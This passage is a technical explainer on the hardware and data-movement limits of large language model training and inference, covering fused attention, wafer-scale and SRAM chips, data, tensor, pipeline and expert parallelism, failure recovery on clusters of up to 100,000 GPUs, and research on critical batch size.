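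A batch can also be too small to fill a large chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared an H100 with an L40S, which has less than half the memory bandwidth, on 32 sequences at a time in 32-bit arithmetic. The L40S was faster, contrary to the roofline prediction, because the multiplications were too small to occupy all of the H100's multiprocessors.

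Arithmetic can instead limit generation when batches are very large. In simulations reported in *LIMINAL* (2025), the tensor cores were at most 1% busy with small batches, but large batches with short contexts kept them fully busy on some designs running the model DeepSeek-V3.

### Fused operations

Programmers can reduce memory traffic by fusing operations, or doing several in a row while the numbers are still on the chip. Attention benefits most. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, a layer with 32 attention heads computes about 2 billion scores, which take up 4.3 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers. Writing them to an H100's memory and reading them back once would take 2.6 milliseconds, while the matrix arithmetic takes about 1.1 milliseconds. Fused attention programs such as FlashAttention work through the scores in small blocks and never write the whole set to memory. *A Systematic Characterization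 of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found these programs among the main operations in text generation.

In training, the backward pass needs those scores again, so the chip has to calculate them a second time. This is usually worthwhile, since arithmetic takes less time than memory traffic. Fusion also takes a lot of engineering, because a program tuned for one chip and number format often runs poorly on another. Even with fusion, the chip still has to read the weights for every token in single-user generation.

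### Larger on-chip memory and wafer-sized chips

More memory on the die lets a chip reuse numbers more often. When matrices are too large to fit, the chip computes the result in square blocks. A block *t* numbers wide gives about *t*/2 operations per byte with 16-bit inputs, so doubling the reuse requires a block that takes up four times as much memory. Rubin needs blocks about 420 numbers wide, and the running totals for each block take up only 0.7 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. Training can therefore run with modest on-chip memory, which helps because memory cells have almost stopped shrinking.

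Generation for a single user needs far more on-chip memory, because the entire model must fit on the chip to avoid slow reads from external memory. SRAM takes six transistors per bit, so even all 80 billion transistors of an H100 would hold only about 1.7 gigabytes. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters would fill about ten such dies and leave no transistors for arithmetic.

Groq, a chip designer, accepts that drawback and spreads a model over many chips that keep their weights in SRAM. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) found that Groq's chips deliver 0.11 times as many FLOP/s per square millimetre as the H100, so matching the H100's speed takes about nine times the silicon. NVIDIA now offers racks of Groq chips to work alongside Rubin. It projects that this will give up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for the largest models.

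Cerebras instead makes one chip out of almost a whole wafer. The largest square that fits on a standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 45,000 square millimetres, as much as 55 H100 dies. Signals between distant cores can stay on the silicon. *The xPU-athalon* puts the speed per square millimetre of Cerebras's CS-3 system close to the H100's. A chip that large is bound to have defects, so it needs spare cores and wiring that bypasses broken ones.

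Memory capacity remains the main weakness. At the H100's transistor density, a wafer made entirely of memory cells would hold about 90 gigabytes, less than a third of what one Rubin GPU has in its memory stacks and too little to hold the weights of Llama 3 70B in 16-bit numbers. A real wafer holds much less because it also needs room for cores. Larger models therefore have to be split across several wafers or have their weights streamed in from outside.

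Epoch AI suggests that on-chip memory could become practical for training, because the number of chips in a run has been growing faster than the size of the models. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, which is 50 megabytes per chip when divided among 16,000 chips. However, training also has to store gradients and intermediate results, which need several times as much memory as the weights.

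## Splitting one training run across many chips

A large model in training doesn't fit on one chip. For each weight, training commonly stores the weight itself, a more precise copy of it, a gradient and two running averages, about 16 bytes in all. A model with 400 billion weights therefore needs 6.4 terabytes, the memory of 80 H100s, before counting any intermediate results. Those 80 chips would take about 19 years to train the model at 40% utilisation. Developers therefore use thousands of chips, and they can divide the work by data, by slices of each matrix, by layers or by experts (parts of a layer that each handle only some of the tokens).

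### Adding up numbers held on different chips

Chips that share a training run often have to add up numbers that each has calculated separately, an operation called an all-reduce. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), the paper behind Epoch AI's estimates, calculates the minimum amount of data the chips must send each other to do this.

Suppose *N* chips hold one number each and all of them need the total. Before any chip can know the total, each of the others must have passed its number on, which takes at least *N* − 1 messages. The *N* − 1 chips that still lack the total must then receive at least one more message each. That makes 2(*N* − 1) messages, and if the chips share them equally, each receives

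2(*N* − 1) / *N*

numbers. For 4 chips this is 1.5, and for 1,000 chips it is 1.998.

A ring of *N* chips can reach this minimum. Each chip cuts its list of numbers into *N* parts and sends one part to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After *N* − 1 rounds, each chip holds the finished total for one part. Another *N* − 1 rounds carry the finished parts to every chip. Traffic per chip hardly grows as the ring gets larger, but the number of rounds grows, and each round adds latency.

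### Splitting by data

In data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the whole model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips exchange no data until the backward pass produces gradients. They then combine their gradients in an all-reduce, so that every copy makes the same weight update.

With 16-bit gradients, each chip receives about 4 bytes per weight in every gradient step. The arithmetic takes 6 FLOP per weight per token. If an H100 runs at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s and its network link carries 50 gigabytes per second, the two take equally long when

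6 × tokens / (4 × 10^14) = 4 / (5 × 10^10), so tokens ≈ 5,300

The number of weights cancels out, so each copy of the model needs at least 5,300 tokens per step, whatever the model's size, to keep its chips from waiting for gradients. A batch of 4 million tokens can therefore keep about 750 copies busy. The real limit on the number of copies is somewhat lower, because the chips have no gradients to send during the forward pass. A larger batch would allow more copies, but enlarging the batch stops being useful beyond a certain size.

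Storing the full model on every chip also wastes memory. Fully sharded data parallelism avoids this by storing only a share of the weights, gradients and running averages on each chip. The chips collect each layer's weights from one another shortly before they need them. If they do this once per step, they send as much data as in an ordinary all-reduce, because collecting the weights replaces the second half of the all-reduce.

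### Splitting each matrix

In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every matrix, and all the chips in the group work on the same tokens. If developers slice one matrix by its outputs and the next by its inputs, each chip can do both multiplications alone, but it ends up with only a partial sum. The chips then have to add their partial sums together and share the result, an operation called an all-reduce, before continuing. This typically happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, or 480 times for a model with 120 layers.

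These exchanges are hard to overlap with arithmetic, because the next multiplication needs their results. For a model with 400 billion weights, 120 layers and a width of 16,384 numbers, sliced across 8 H100s, each layer takes about 6.3 microseconds of arithmetic per token, and the exchanges take about 4.6 microseconds over the 50-gigabyte-per-second network. NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs in the same server, is about eight times as fast (Si, Balaji and colleagues, *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, Meta, 2025), which cuts the exchanges to 0.6 microseconds.

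Across 64 chips, the arithmetic would fall to 0.8 microseconds, but exchanging data over the ordinary network would take 5.2 microseconds. Slicing each matrix in both directions reduces the traffic, but halving each chip's traffic then takes four times as many chips. The slices also get too small as chips are added. Cutting a width of 16,384 into 16 slices leaves each one 1,024 wide, already close to the H100's minimum of about 900.

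Programmers can reduce the waiting by having chips start multiplying as soon as the first piece of data arrives. In a test on one server, Si and colleagues used this method to make tensor-parallel work run 1.57 times as fast.

### Splitting by layers

In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few whole layers, called a stage. When a chip finishes its stage, it sends the results to the chip that holds the next stage. The traffic is light because only one list of numbers per token crosses each boundary between stages. The backward pass sends gradients in the opposite direction.

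The problem is idle time. If the whole batch went through 16 stages together, only one stage would be working at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches that follow each other through the stages. The first stages still run out of work while the last ones finish, and engineers call this gap the pipeline bubble. With *p* stages and *m* microbatches,

idle share = (*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *m*)

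In a 16-stage pipeline, chips are idle 48% of the time with 16 microbatches and 19% with 64. But splitting a batch into more microbatches leaves fewer tokens in each, so the chips reread their weights more often and multiply smaller matrices.

Better schedules have shrunk the bubble. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, gave each chip several separate blocks of layers, so that every microbatch passes through the chips several times. With four blocks per chip, 16 microbatches leave the chips as little idle time as 64 did with one block, but the chips must send more messages. A later schedule can remove the bubble. An earlier stage needs only the effect of its outputs on the error, so a chip can calculate and send that first, then calculate the gradients of its own weights when it would otherwise be idle.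 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that this takes about twice the memory and at least 2*p* − 1 microbatches.

Stages also have to take the same amount of time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta gave the first and last stages of Llama 3 405B one layer fewer each, because the first had extra data to store and the last had to calculate the model's output.

### Splitting by experts

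Some models replace part of each layer with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. In expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts, and each token's numbers are sent to the chip with the chosen expert in every layer, during both the forward and backward passes. Total traffic rises little as chips are added, because each token can move only once per exchange, however many chips there are.

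Routers don't spread tokens evenly, however. If one chip in a group of 64 receives twice the average number of tokens, the other 63 have to wait and the layer takes twice as long. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume perfectly even routing, so their limits are optimistic for mixture-of-experts models.

Uneven routing also makes the traffic hard to plan. When a model generates text, the program often sets the size of each message before the router has run, so it has to allow for every token going to the same expert, and most of the message is padding. Si and colleagues wrote communication code that reads the actual token counts at the last moment. With it and other changes, Llama 4 Maverick's time per generated token improved by 15 to 80%, depending on the setup. They tested this only for generating text, where messages are much smaller than in training.

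### Why developers combine the methods

The table gives Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas for how many numbers the chips send across the whole cluster in one gradient step. *N* is the number of chips the method divides the work among, *P* the number of weights, *b* the number of tokens in a batch, *L* the number of layers, *d* the width of a layer's input and *f* the layer's inner width.

| Split by | Each chip holds | It exchanges | Total traffic per step |
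|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A copy of the model | Gradients, once per step | 2*P*(*N* − 1) |
| Matrix slices | Part of every matrix | Partial sums, in every layer | about 8*bL*√(*dfN*) |
| Layers | A few whole layers | Results, at each stage boundary | 2*bd*(*N* − 1) |
| Experts | Some experts in each layer | Tokens' numbers, in every layer | 2*bd*(*L* − 1)(*N* − 1)/*N* |

The traffic from each method depends on its own *N*, but the number of chips is the product of all the *N*s. Splitting 10 ways by data and 10 ways by layers uses 100 chips and creates far less traffic than splitting 100 ways by either one. For a model without experts, the formulas imply that a cluster 16 times as large should have twice as many copies of the model, twice as many stages and four times as many slices.

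Falcon-180B is a good example. Epoch AI gives its layout as 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism:

64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs

The training run used 64 copies of the model, each spread over 64 chips in 8 stages of 8 chips. Every chip held a 64th of the 180 billion weights, or 2.8 billion. With a batch of 4 million tokens, each copy received about 62,500 tokens per step, well above the 5,300 it would need on H100s. Each chip had to receive about 11 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients.

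None of the methods alone could have used 4,096 chips. With data parallelism, each chip would have had only about 1,000 tokens per step and 720 gigabytes of gradients to receive. Pipeline parallelism would have had only Falcon's 80 layers to divide among the chips, and tensor parallelism would have cut the matrices into slices about four numbers wide.

Developers also have to fit the methods to the network. Si and colleagues report that in Meta's largest cluster, messages between racks take 7 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack, messages between zones of the same building take 15 times as long, and messages between buildings take 30 times as long. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where it can use NVLink, but they can put copies of the model in different buildings because the copies exchange gradients only once per step. This is why real layouts depart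 from the formulas. Llama 3 405B used four times as many chips as Falcon, with twice as many copies and twice as many stages, but still 8 slices, because its servers held 8 GPUs.

### Measured utilisation up to 16,000 chips

Narayanan and colleagues reached 52% of peak speed in 2021 with a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs. In *MegaScale* (2024), ByteDance's engineers reported 55.2% for a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. That was 1.34 times the figure they got with Megatron-LM, the software Narayanan and colleagues had developed. The ByteDance engineers attribute the gain to changes throughout the system, including better overlap between communication and arithmetic.

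Training Llama 3 405B reached 43% utilisation on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. Meta's engineers attribute the drop to keeping the batch at 16 million tokens while doubling the copies of the model from 64 to 128, which halved the sequences each copy received from 32 to 16. Doubling the chips still made the run 1.86 times as fast. In a later stage, with sequences 16 times as long, utilisation was 38%.

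In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024), Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues found much larger losses. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters using fully sharded data parallelism, gave every H100 two sequences of 4,096 tokens, and increased the number of chips from 8 to 2,048. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, the speed of each chip fell by 37%, so 16 times as many chips did about ten times as much work. The power each chip used fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts.

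Bandwidth alone probably doesn't explain this, since 8,192 tokens per chip is more than the 5,300 calculated above. The software collected the weights around a ring, and the growing number of rounds made latency the main bottleneck. Adding tensor parallelism shortened the rings and raised throughput on 2,048 chips by 53%, which would nearly cancel the 37% loss.

In another test, Fernandez and colleagues kept the batch at 32 sequences and went from 16 chips to 256. Utilisation fell from 40% to under 15%, even with the best layout they could find. This limits how much extra chips can speed up a fixed job, but the job in this test was small. When Llama 3 was trained on 16,384 chips, each chip did over 100 times as much arithmetic per gradient step as each of the 256 chips did here.

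In the same study, utilisation with the best layout for each chip was 60% on A100s and 41% on H100s. The H100 does arithmetic more than three times as fast as the A100, but its NVLink and memory bandwidth are only about 50% higher.

### Measured utilisation on 100,000 chips

Engineers at Meta have since tested a run on 98,304 H100s in four buildings (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). They divided the chips into 12 groups of 8,192, each with its own copy of a model with several trillion parameters. Each chip did about 4.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, slightly more than in the Llama 3 runs. The paper doesn't specify whether the arithmetic was in 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so this is either 46% or 23% of the H100's peak, respectively.

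Going from 16,384 to 98,304 chips therefore seems to have slowed each chip little or not at all. The main reason is that the job grew too. Steps took about 20 seconds, which for a model with 3 trillion weights implies a batch of around 50 million tokens, three times Llama 3's. Each chip would hold about 370 million of those weights and, even with 32-bit gradients, would receive less than 3 gigabytes per step. The engineers measured 40 gigabytes per second for such exchanges in a separate test, and at that rate the transfer would take under a tenth of a second. The result is encouraging for very large models, but it doesn't show that 100,000 chips could train a smaller one efficiently.

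| Training run | Chips | Parameters | Speed per chip (10^12 FLOP/s) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues | 3,072 | 1 trillion | 163 | 52% |
| *MegaScale* | 12,288 | 175 billion | – | 55% |
| Llama 3 | 8,192 | 405 billion | 430 | 43% |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 405 billion | 400 | 41% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 98,304 | several trillion | 450 | 46% or 23% |

Better communication software also helped. NVIDIA's standard library first copies data into a buffer. This copying occupies some of the GPU's cores and splits the data into pieces too small to use a long link's full capacity. Meta's replacement sends the data directly from one GPU's memory to another's. Si and colleagues report that it shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%.

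Reports from smaller clusters describe similar work. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) presents a scheduler that assigns the parts of a training run that exchange a lot of data to chips close together in the network, which raised training speed by 10.6% on more than 9,600 GPUs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports on training a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 to 4,096 GPUs. After changes to the model, the communication software and the network, the largest setup kept about 80% of the efficiency of the smaller ones. Each of its GPUs processed 723 tokens per second, or about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

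Engineers have considerably reduced the losses from data movement, mostly by having chips send data while they compute and by finding better ways to divide the work among them. But when each chip has too little arithmetic per step, it finishes computing before the transfer ends and has to wait. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore expect utilisation to fall in training runs above about 10^28 FLOP.

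### Failures and slow chips

The utilisation figures above describe clusters that are running normally. Over a whole run, developers also lose time when something breaks:

useful share of peak = utilisation × share of time spent on useful training

In ordinary training, every chip has to take part in every step, so one failure stops them all. Engineers then replace the broken part, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the steps that came after it. The Llama 3 405B training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. It used 16,384 GPUs, so each GPU and its share of the server caused an interruption about once in six years. Meta still spent over 90% of the time on useful training. At 41% utilisation during that time, the chips averaged at least 37% of their peak speed over the whole period.

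A later job on about 32,000 GPUs did better, at 95 to 97%. Salpekar and colleagues report that faulty GPU arithmetic, previously the most common cause of interruptions, fell to fourth after engineers fixed specific faults and removed unreliable chips sooner. Memory became the most common cause.

With more chips, failures come more often and recovery takes longer. Starting the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The whole recovery took up to 10 minutes. At one failure every 18 minutes, the rate Salpekar and colleagues give, a 10-minute recovery would leave only 8 useful minutes in every 18, or 44%.

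That failure rate may be too high. The paper describes it as an estimate in one place and as production data in another, and it is higher than the rate extrapolated from Meta's smaller jobs. The next table scales the failure rates of those jobs up to 98,304 GPUs, assuming 10 minutes per recovery and not counting repeated work.

| Source of the failure rate | Time between failures | Useful time |
|---|---|---|
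| Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs | 31 minutes | 68% |
| The job on about 32,000 GPUs | 51 minutes | 80% |
| The paper's rate for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 44% |

Even the best of these rates would waste a fifth of an expensive cluster. Meta's solution is to let the other copies of the model keep training when one copy loses a chip. The broken copy restarts in the background, fetches the current weights from a healthy copy, and contributes a gradient of zero to the step in progress. After the all-reduce, it makes the same weight update as the others and is synchronized with them again.

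Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises useful time from 44% to 80%, by cutting the full stop from 10 minutes to 3. (Their printed formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12, but the result is correct for 11/12.) They based the calculation on one short test in which they deliberately shut down a copy. The cluster stalled for about 3 minutes after the failure and another 100 seconds when the copy rejoined. Counting both delays, useful time would be about 71%. The 3-minute total appears to assume two fixes that the engineers had not yet tested at full scale.

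When a copy is lost for a while, some steps also train on less data. To see whether this harms the model, the engineers trained smaller models on 256 GPUs and repeatedly removed copies. The results fluctuated briefly but ended up indistinguishable from those of normal training. It is reasonable to expect the same at full scale, though nobody has run that comparison.

Some chips slow down instead of failing. This can be worse than a crash, because one slow chip can hold back thousands of others without triggering an alarm. Meta's engineers find slow chips by measuring how long each GPU spends in every exchange of data. The slow GPU reaches each exchange last, so it spends the least time waiting. Their tool for finding faulty servers identified the right one in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures that made a job hang.

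Chips that produce wrong results are harder to find. On the 32,000-GPU job, seven servers caused 37 interruptions from numerical errors, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped to enormous values.

### Larger groups of tightly linked chips

The limit of 8 slices comes from the number of GPUs in a server, which manufacturers can change. NVIDIA's GB200 racks connect 72 GPUs by NVLink, compared with 8 in an H100 server. All 64 chips that held one copy of Falcon-180B would fit in such a rack, and only the gradients would have to cross the slower network.

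If each matrix in the 400-billion-parameter model were split across 16 H100s linked by NVLink, each layer would need 3.1 microseconds of arithmetic and 0.6 microseconds of communication per token. Across 64 chips, arithmetic would fall to 0.8 microseconds, but communication would stay at about 0.6. A rack of 72 chips therefore makes 16 or perhaps 32 slices practical, but 64 slices would lose much of their speed unless programmers could overlap communication with arithmetic. The GB200's chips and links are both roughly twice as fast as the H100's, so the ratio of arithmetic to communication time should be similar.

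Splitting each stage into more slices also lets a developer use fewer stages for the same number of chips, which shrinks the pipeline bubble. Mixture-of-experts models may gain even more, because tokens could reach experts on dozens of chips without leaving the rack. Fernandez and colleagues expected larger groups to reduce the time lost to communication, but they did not test any.

Software can extend a group of chips a little further. Si and colleagues split matrices across two servers and scheduled the slow transfer between the servers to run while the chips within each server exchanged data over NVLink. Each slow transfer has to overlap with several fast ones, so the method works only while most of the group shares a server.

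A cluster of 100,000 chips would consist of about 1,400 racks of 72 chips each. Developers can spread a model's layers over several racks, but they soon run out of layers. Most of the remaining growth has to come from more copies of the model, and every copy needs its own share of the batch.

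## How large a training batch can usefully be

With data parallelism, a developer who adds copies of a model needs a larger batch to keep them all busy. The larger batch shortens the run only if it lets the model train in fewer gradient steps, and this reduction in steps shrinks as batches grow.

### Noise in the gradient

Each update to the weights uses the average of the gradients from all the examples in a batch. These gradients differ because a recipe and a page of computer code, for example, push the weights in different directions. Ideally, the update would use the true gradient, which is the average over all the text the model could learn from. The average over a random batch of *B* examples differs from the true gradient by an error that shrinks as 1/√*B*, so four times as many examples halve the error. Once the error is small compared with the gradient, halving it again hardly changes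 the update.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much this matters for the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. In the simplest version of their argument, the loss curves equally in every direction, by an amount *c*. An update of size ε then lowers the loss on average by

ε|*G*|² − ½*c*ε²(|*G*|² + *V*/*B*)

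where *G* is the true gradient and *V* is the total variance of the single-example gradients. The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the cost of overshooting, which noise makes worse. With the best choice of ε,

progress per step = largest possible progress / (1 + noise scale / *B*)

gradient noise scale = *V* / |*G*|²

With a batch a tenth the size of the noise scale, each step makes 9% of the largest possible progress per step, and doubling the batch nearly doubles that. With a batch equal to the noise scale, each step makes 50%. At ten times the noise scale, each step makes 91%, and doubling the batch adds only 4 percentage points.

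The noise scale usually rises during training. At first, the gradients from most examples point in similar directions. As the model learns the common patterns, the true gradient shrinks while the variation between examples' gradients remains.

### Trading steps for examples

Averaging over a whole training run gives a relation between the number of steps *S* and the number of examples *E* that a model needs to reach a chosen loss:

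(*S*/*S*min − 1) × (*E*/*E*min − 1) = 1

*S*min is the fewest steps that could reach that loss, with an unlimited batch, and *E*min is the fewest examples, with very small batches. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as *B*crit = *E*min/*S*min. Since *E* = *B* × *S*, it follows that

*S* = *S*min × (1 + *B*crit/*B*)

*E* = *E*min × (1 + *B*/*B*crit)

At the critical batch size, both brackets equal 2, so the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. At five times the critical batch size, it takes only 1.2 times the minimum steps but 6 times the minimum examples. A developer with enough money and data can therefore exceed the critical batch size to reduce the number of steps, but no batch size can reduce it below *S*min.

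They tested this on image classifiers, game-playing agents and other models. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a simple image model to over 10 million observations for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2, and the noise scale predicted it to within roughly a factor of ten. The only language model they tested was small and of a type that predates the Transformer.

### Measurements on language models

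In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each model, they set a target loss using a run with small batches of 131,000 tokens, then counted the steps needed to reach it with batches of up to 8.4 million tokens, tuning the training settings. The table shows values from their fitted curve for the largest model.

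| Batch (million tokens) | Gradient steps | Training tokens (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 173,000 | 23 |
| 1.3 | 21,000 | 27 |
| 5.7 | 7,800 | 44 |
| 57 | 4,300 | 240 |

The last row lies well outside the tested range, but it shows how the trade-off worsens as batches grow. Increasing the batch size from 0.13 to 1.3 million tokens cuts the number of training steps by nearly 90% and requires 20% more training text. A tenfold increase from 5.7 to 57 million tokens cuts the remaining steps by less than half and requires over five times as much text.

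Zhang and colleagues call a batch size critical when training with it takes 20% more tokens than training with a small batch. For this model, that size is 1.3 million tokens. Under the 2018 definition, where training takes twice the minimum number of tokens, it is 5.7 million. Published critical batch sizes can therefore differ by a factor of four or five because of the definition alone.

Using the 20% definition, they found that the critical batch size depends on the number of training tokens *D*:

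*B* = 17.75 × *D*^0.47

with both quantities in tokens. (The paper prints a coefficient of 22.91, for batches counted in sequences of 512 tokens. It says *D* is in billions, but its own forecasts only work if *D* is in millions.) Doubling the training text raises the critical batch size by about 39%. For 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 23 million tokens per batch.

The formula comes from a single model size, 302 million parameters, trained on between 1.7 and 25 billion tokens, so applying it to 10 trillion tokens is a 400-fold extrapolation. A small error in the exponent would matter little. With 0.42 or 0.52 instead of 0.47, the answer would still be between about 17 and 31 million. The more serious risk is that the power law stops holding somewhere between 25 billion and 10 trillion tokens.

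Model size affects the critical batch size much less than the amount of training text does. When the researchers held the text at about 3 billion tokens and made the model eight times larger, the critical batch size in their fit rose only 20%. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the same dependence on the amount of text, using different text, a different training schedule and the 2018 definition of critical batch size. Its exponent was 0.46 when fitted to small runs and about 0.5 when larger runs were included. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a different formula and also finds that the effect of batch size depends on the amount of text and hardly at all on model size.

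The 2018 equation fails for small batches. It implies that the smallest batch always makes the best use of data, but when Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 610 million parameters on a fixed amount of text, they got the lowest loss, 2.563, with 252 sequences per batch. The loss was slightly higher with 63 sequences, at 2.579, and much higher with 8,064, at 2.891.

### How fast the critical batch size grows with compute

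Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a theoretical reason to expect the critical batch size to grow slowly. The closer a model's predictions are to the real distribution of text, the more samples it takes to tell the two apart, and so to find a change that improves the model. This suggests that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part of the loss that a better model could remove. Reducible loss is roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of training compute, so the critical batch size would grow roughly in proportion to that root.

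The measurements suggest somewhat faster growth. Bergsma and colleagues also checked whether loss predicts the critical batch size, and no single power law fitted all their models, whereas one based on training tokens did. They quote another formula, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for the batch that gives the lowest loss:

*B* = 0.292 × *C*^0.327

where *C* is training compute in FLOP. The table compares the four results, assuming that developers increase tokens with the square root of compute.

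| Source | Batch grows with | Growth for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, theory | Compute^0.17 | 3.2 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens^0.47 | 5.1 times |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Tokens^0.5 | 5.6 times |
| DeepSeek, lowest-loss batch | Compute^0.33 | 9.6 times |

All of these are far below 1,000. To do 1,000 times the computation in the same time, a developer needs 1,000 times as many chips of the same speed and utilisation. If the batch grows fivefold, the number of copies can grow about fivefold, so each copy has to spread over about 200 times as many chips. The model would be only about 32 times larger, so each chip would hold about a sixth as many weights. The number of gradient steps would rise about sixfold.

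Developers can use larger batches effectively by training a smaller model on more text. In one comparison by Bergsma and colleagues, both models used large batches, and a model with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter needed less compute and less time to reach the target performance than one with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. The time result assumes that each step takes longer in proportion to the model's size. If a developer could split the larger model well enough that its steps took no longer than the smaller model's, it would reach the target sooner but use more compute.

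### Direct measurements and growing batches

The noise scale, which OpenAI's report on GPT-3 mentions, takes little compute to measure. But the theory behind it assumes the simplest kind of weight update and a loss that curves equally in all directions, and neither assumption holds for language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, a family of openly published models from the Allen Institute for AI.

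The researchers took saved copies of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models from different points in training. From each copy they started several short runs with different batch sizes, trained each on 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch size that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend.

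The 17-million-token figure is approximate. At that batch size, the test's 2 billion tokens last only about 120 steps, so a run that needed more steps to recover from the change would have failed. Merrill and colleagues say that a longer test could give a higher figure, and that they chose the 0.01 tolerance arbitrarily.

A plateau in the useful batch size would conflict with the power law, but only slightly at present scales. For training on 10 trillion tokens, the power law gives a batch size of 23 million tokens, close to the plateau. For 100 trillion, it gives 67 million, four times the plateau.

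Because the critical batch size is small at first, it makes sense to start with small batches and enlarge them later. The same researchers tried this by training the 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, followed by a final phase of 50 billion. They doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. The next table compares this with two fixed batch sizes. Lower is better in the last two columns.

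| Batch (million tokens) | Steps saved | Final loss | Error on question-answering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 throughout | – | 2.549 | 1.000 |
| 4.2, rising to 17 | 43% | 2.543 | 1.008 |
| 17 throughout | 75% | 2.551 | 1.019 |

Merrill and colleagues conclude that growing the batch during training saves steps without harming the model, while using a large batch from the start does some harm. The evidence for that harm is weak, because the run that kept the batch at 17 million throughout finished with a loss only 0.002 higher than the small-batch run, well within the tolerance they used to define the critical batch size. Small batches did slightly better on the question-answering tests, but a developer short of time might easily accept that difference to save three quarters of the steps.

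Growing the batch should save more steps in longer runs, because they spend a larger share of their tokens at the full batch size. If the plateau lasted through the 4 trillion tokens of the model's original training, the same schedule would save about 70% of the steps.

### Optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a weight update. The language-model results above come mostly from training with Adam, which scales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes the update about equally strong in every direction.

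The optimiser probably affects the critical batch size. With very large batches, progress is limited by uneven curvature rather than noise, because the steepest directions force the optimiser to take small steps. An optimiser that handles uneven curvature better lowers *S*min more than *E*min, which raises the ratio *E*min/*S*min. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. Momentum made little difference with small batches, but its effect grew with each doubling of the batch size.

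*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) is mainly theoretical but cites large-scale experiments in which Muon stayed efficient at increasingly large batches. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon reached a target loss faster than Adam, but warns that this alone is little evidence about the critical batch size. If Muon needed 30% fewer steps at every batch size, *S*min and *E*min would both fall by 30% and their ratio would stay the same. The run would finish sooner but couldn't make good use of more copies.

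### Batch sizes in the largest training runs

GPT-3 used 3.2 million tokens per batch, Falcon-180B about 4 million and Llama 3 405B up to 16 million. Meta's test on 98,304 GPUs probably used around 50 million, but it focused on speed and recovery from failures, so it doesn't show how well a model learns from batches that large.

These figures roughly match the formulas. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens, the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives 21 million tokens per batch, and DeepSeek's gives 54 million. On H100s, where each copy of the model needs at least 5,300 tokens per step, a batch of 21 million tokens could keep about 3,900 copies busy, compared with 750 for a batch of 4 million. The run would take about 470,000 steps instead of 2 million, even with 20% more text.

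Developers rarely test whether larger batches would have worked as well, because a proper test requires repeating expensive runs. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) says that costs have severely limited research on the best batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, with 10.4 billion training tokens, batches of 2 million tokens reached a best loss within 0.004 of the best with smaller batches. The formula puts the 20% point for that much text at about 0.9 million tokens, so it may underestimate the usable batch size for some training methods. The researchers left tests on more text for later because of the cost.

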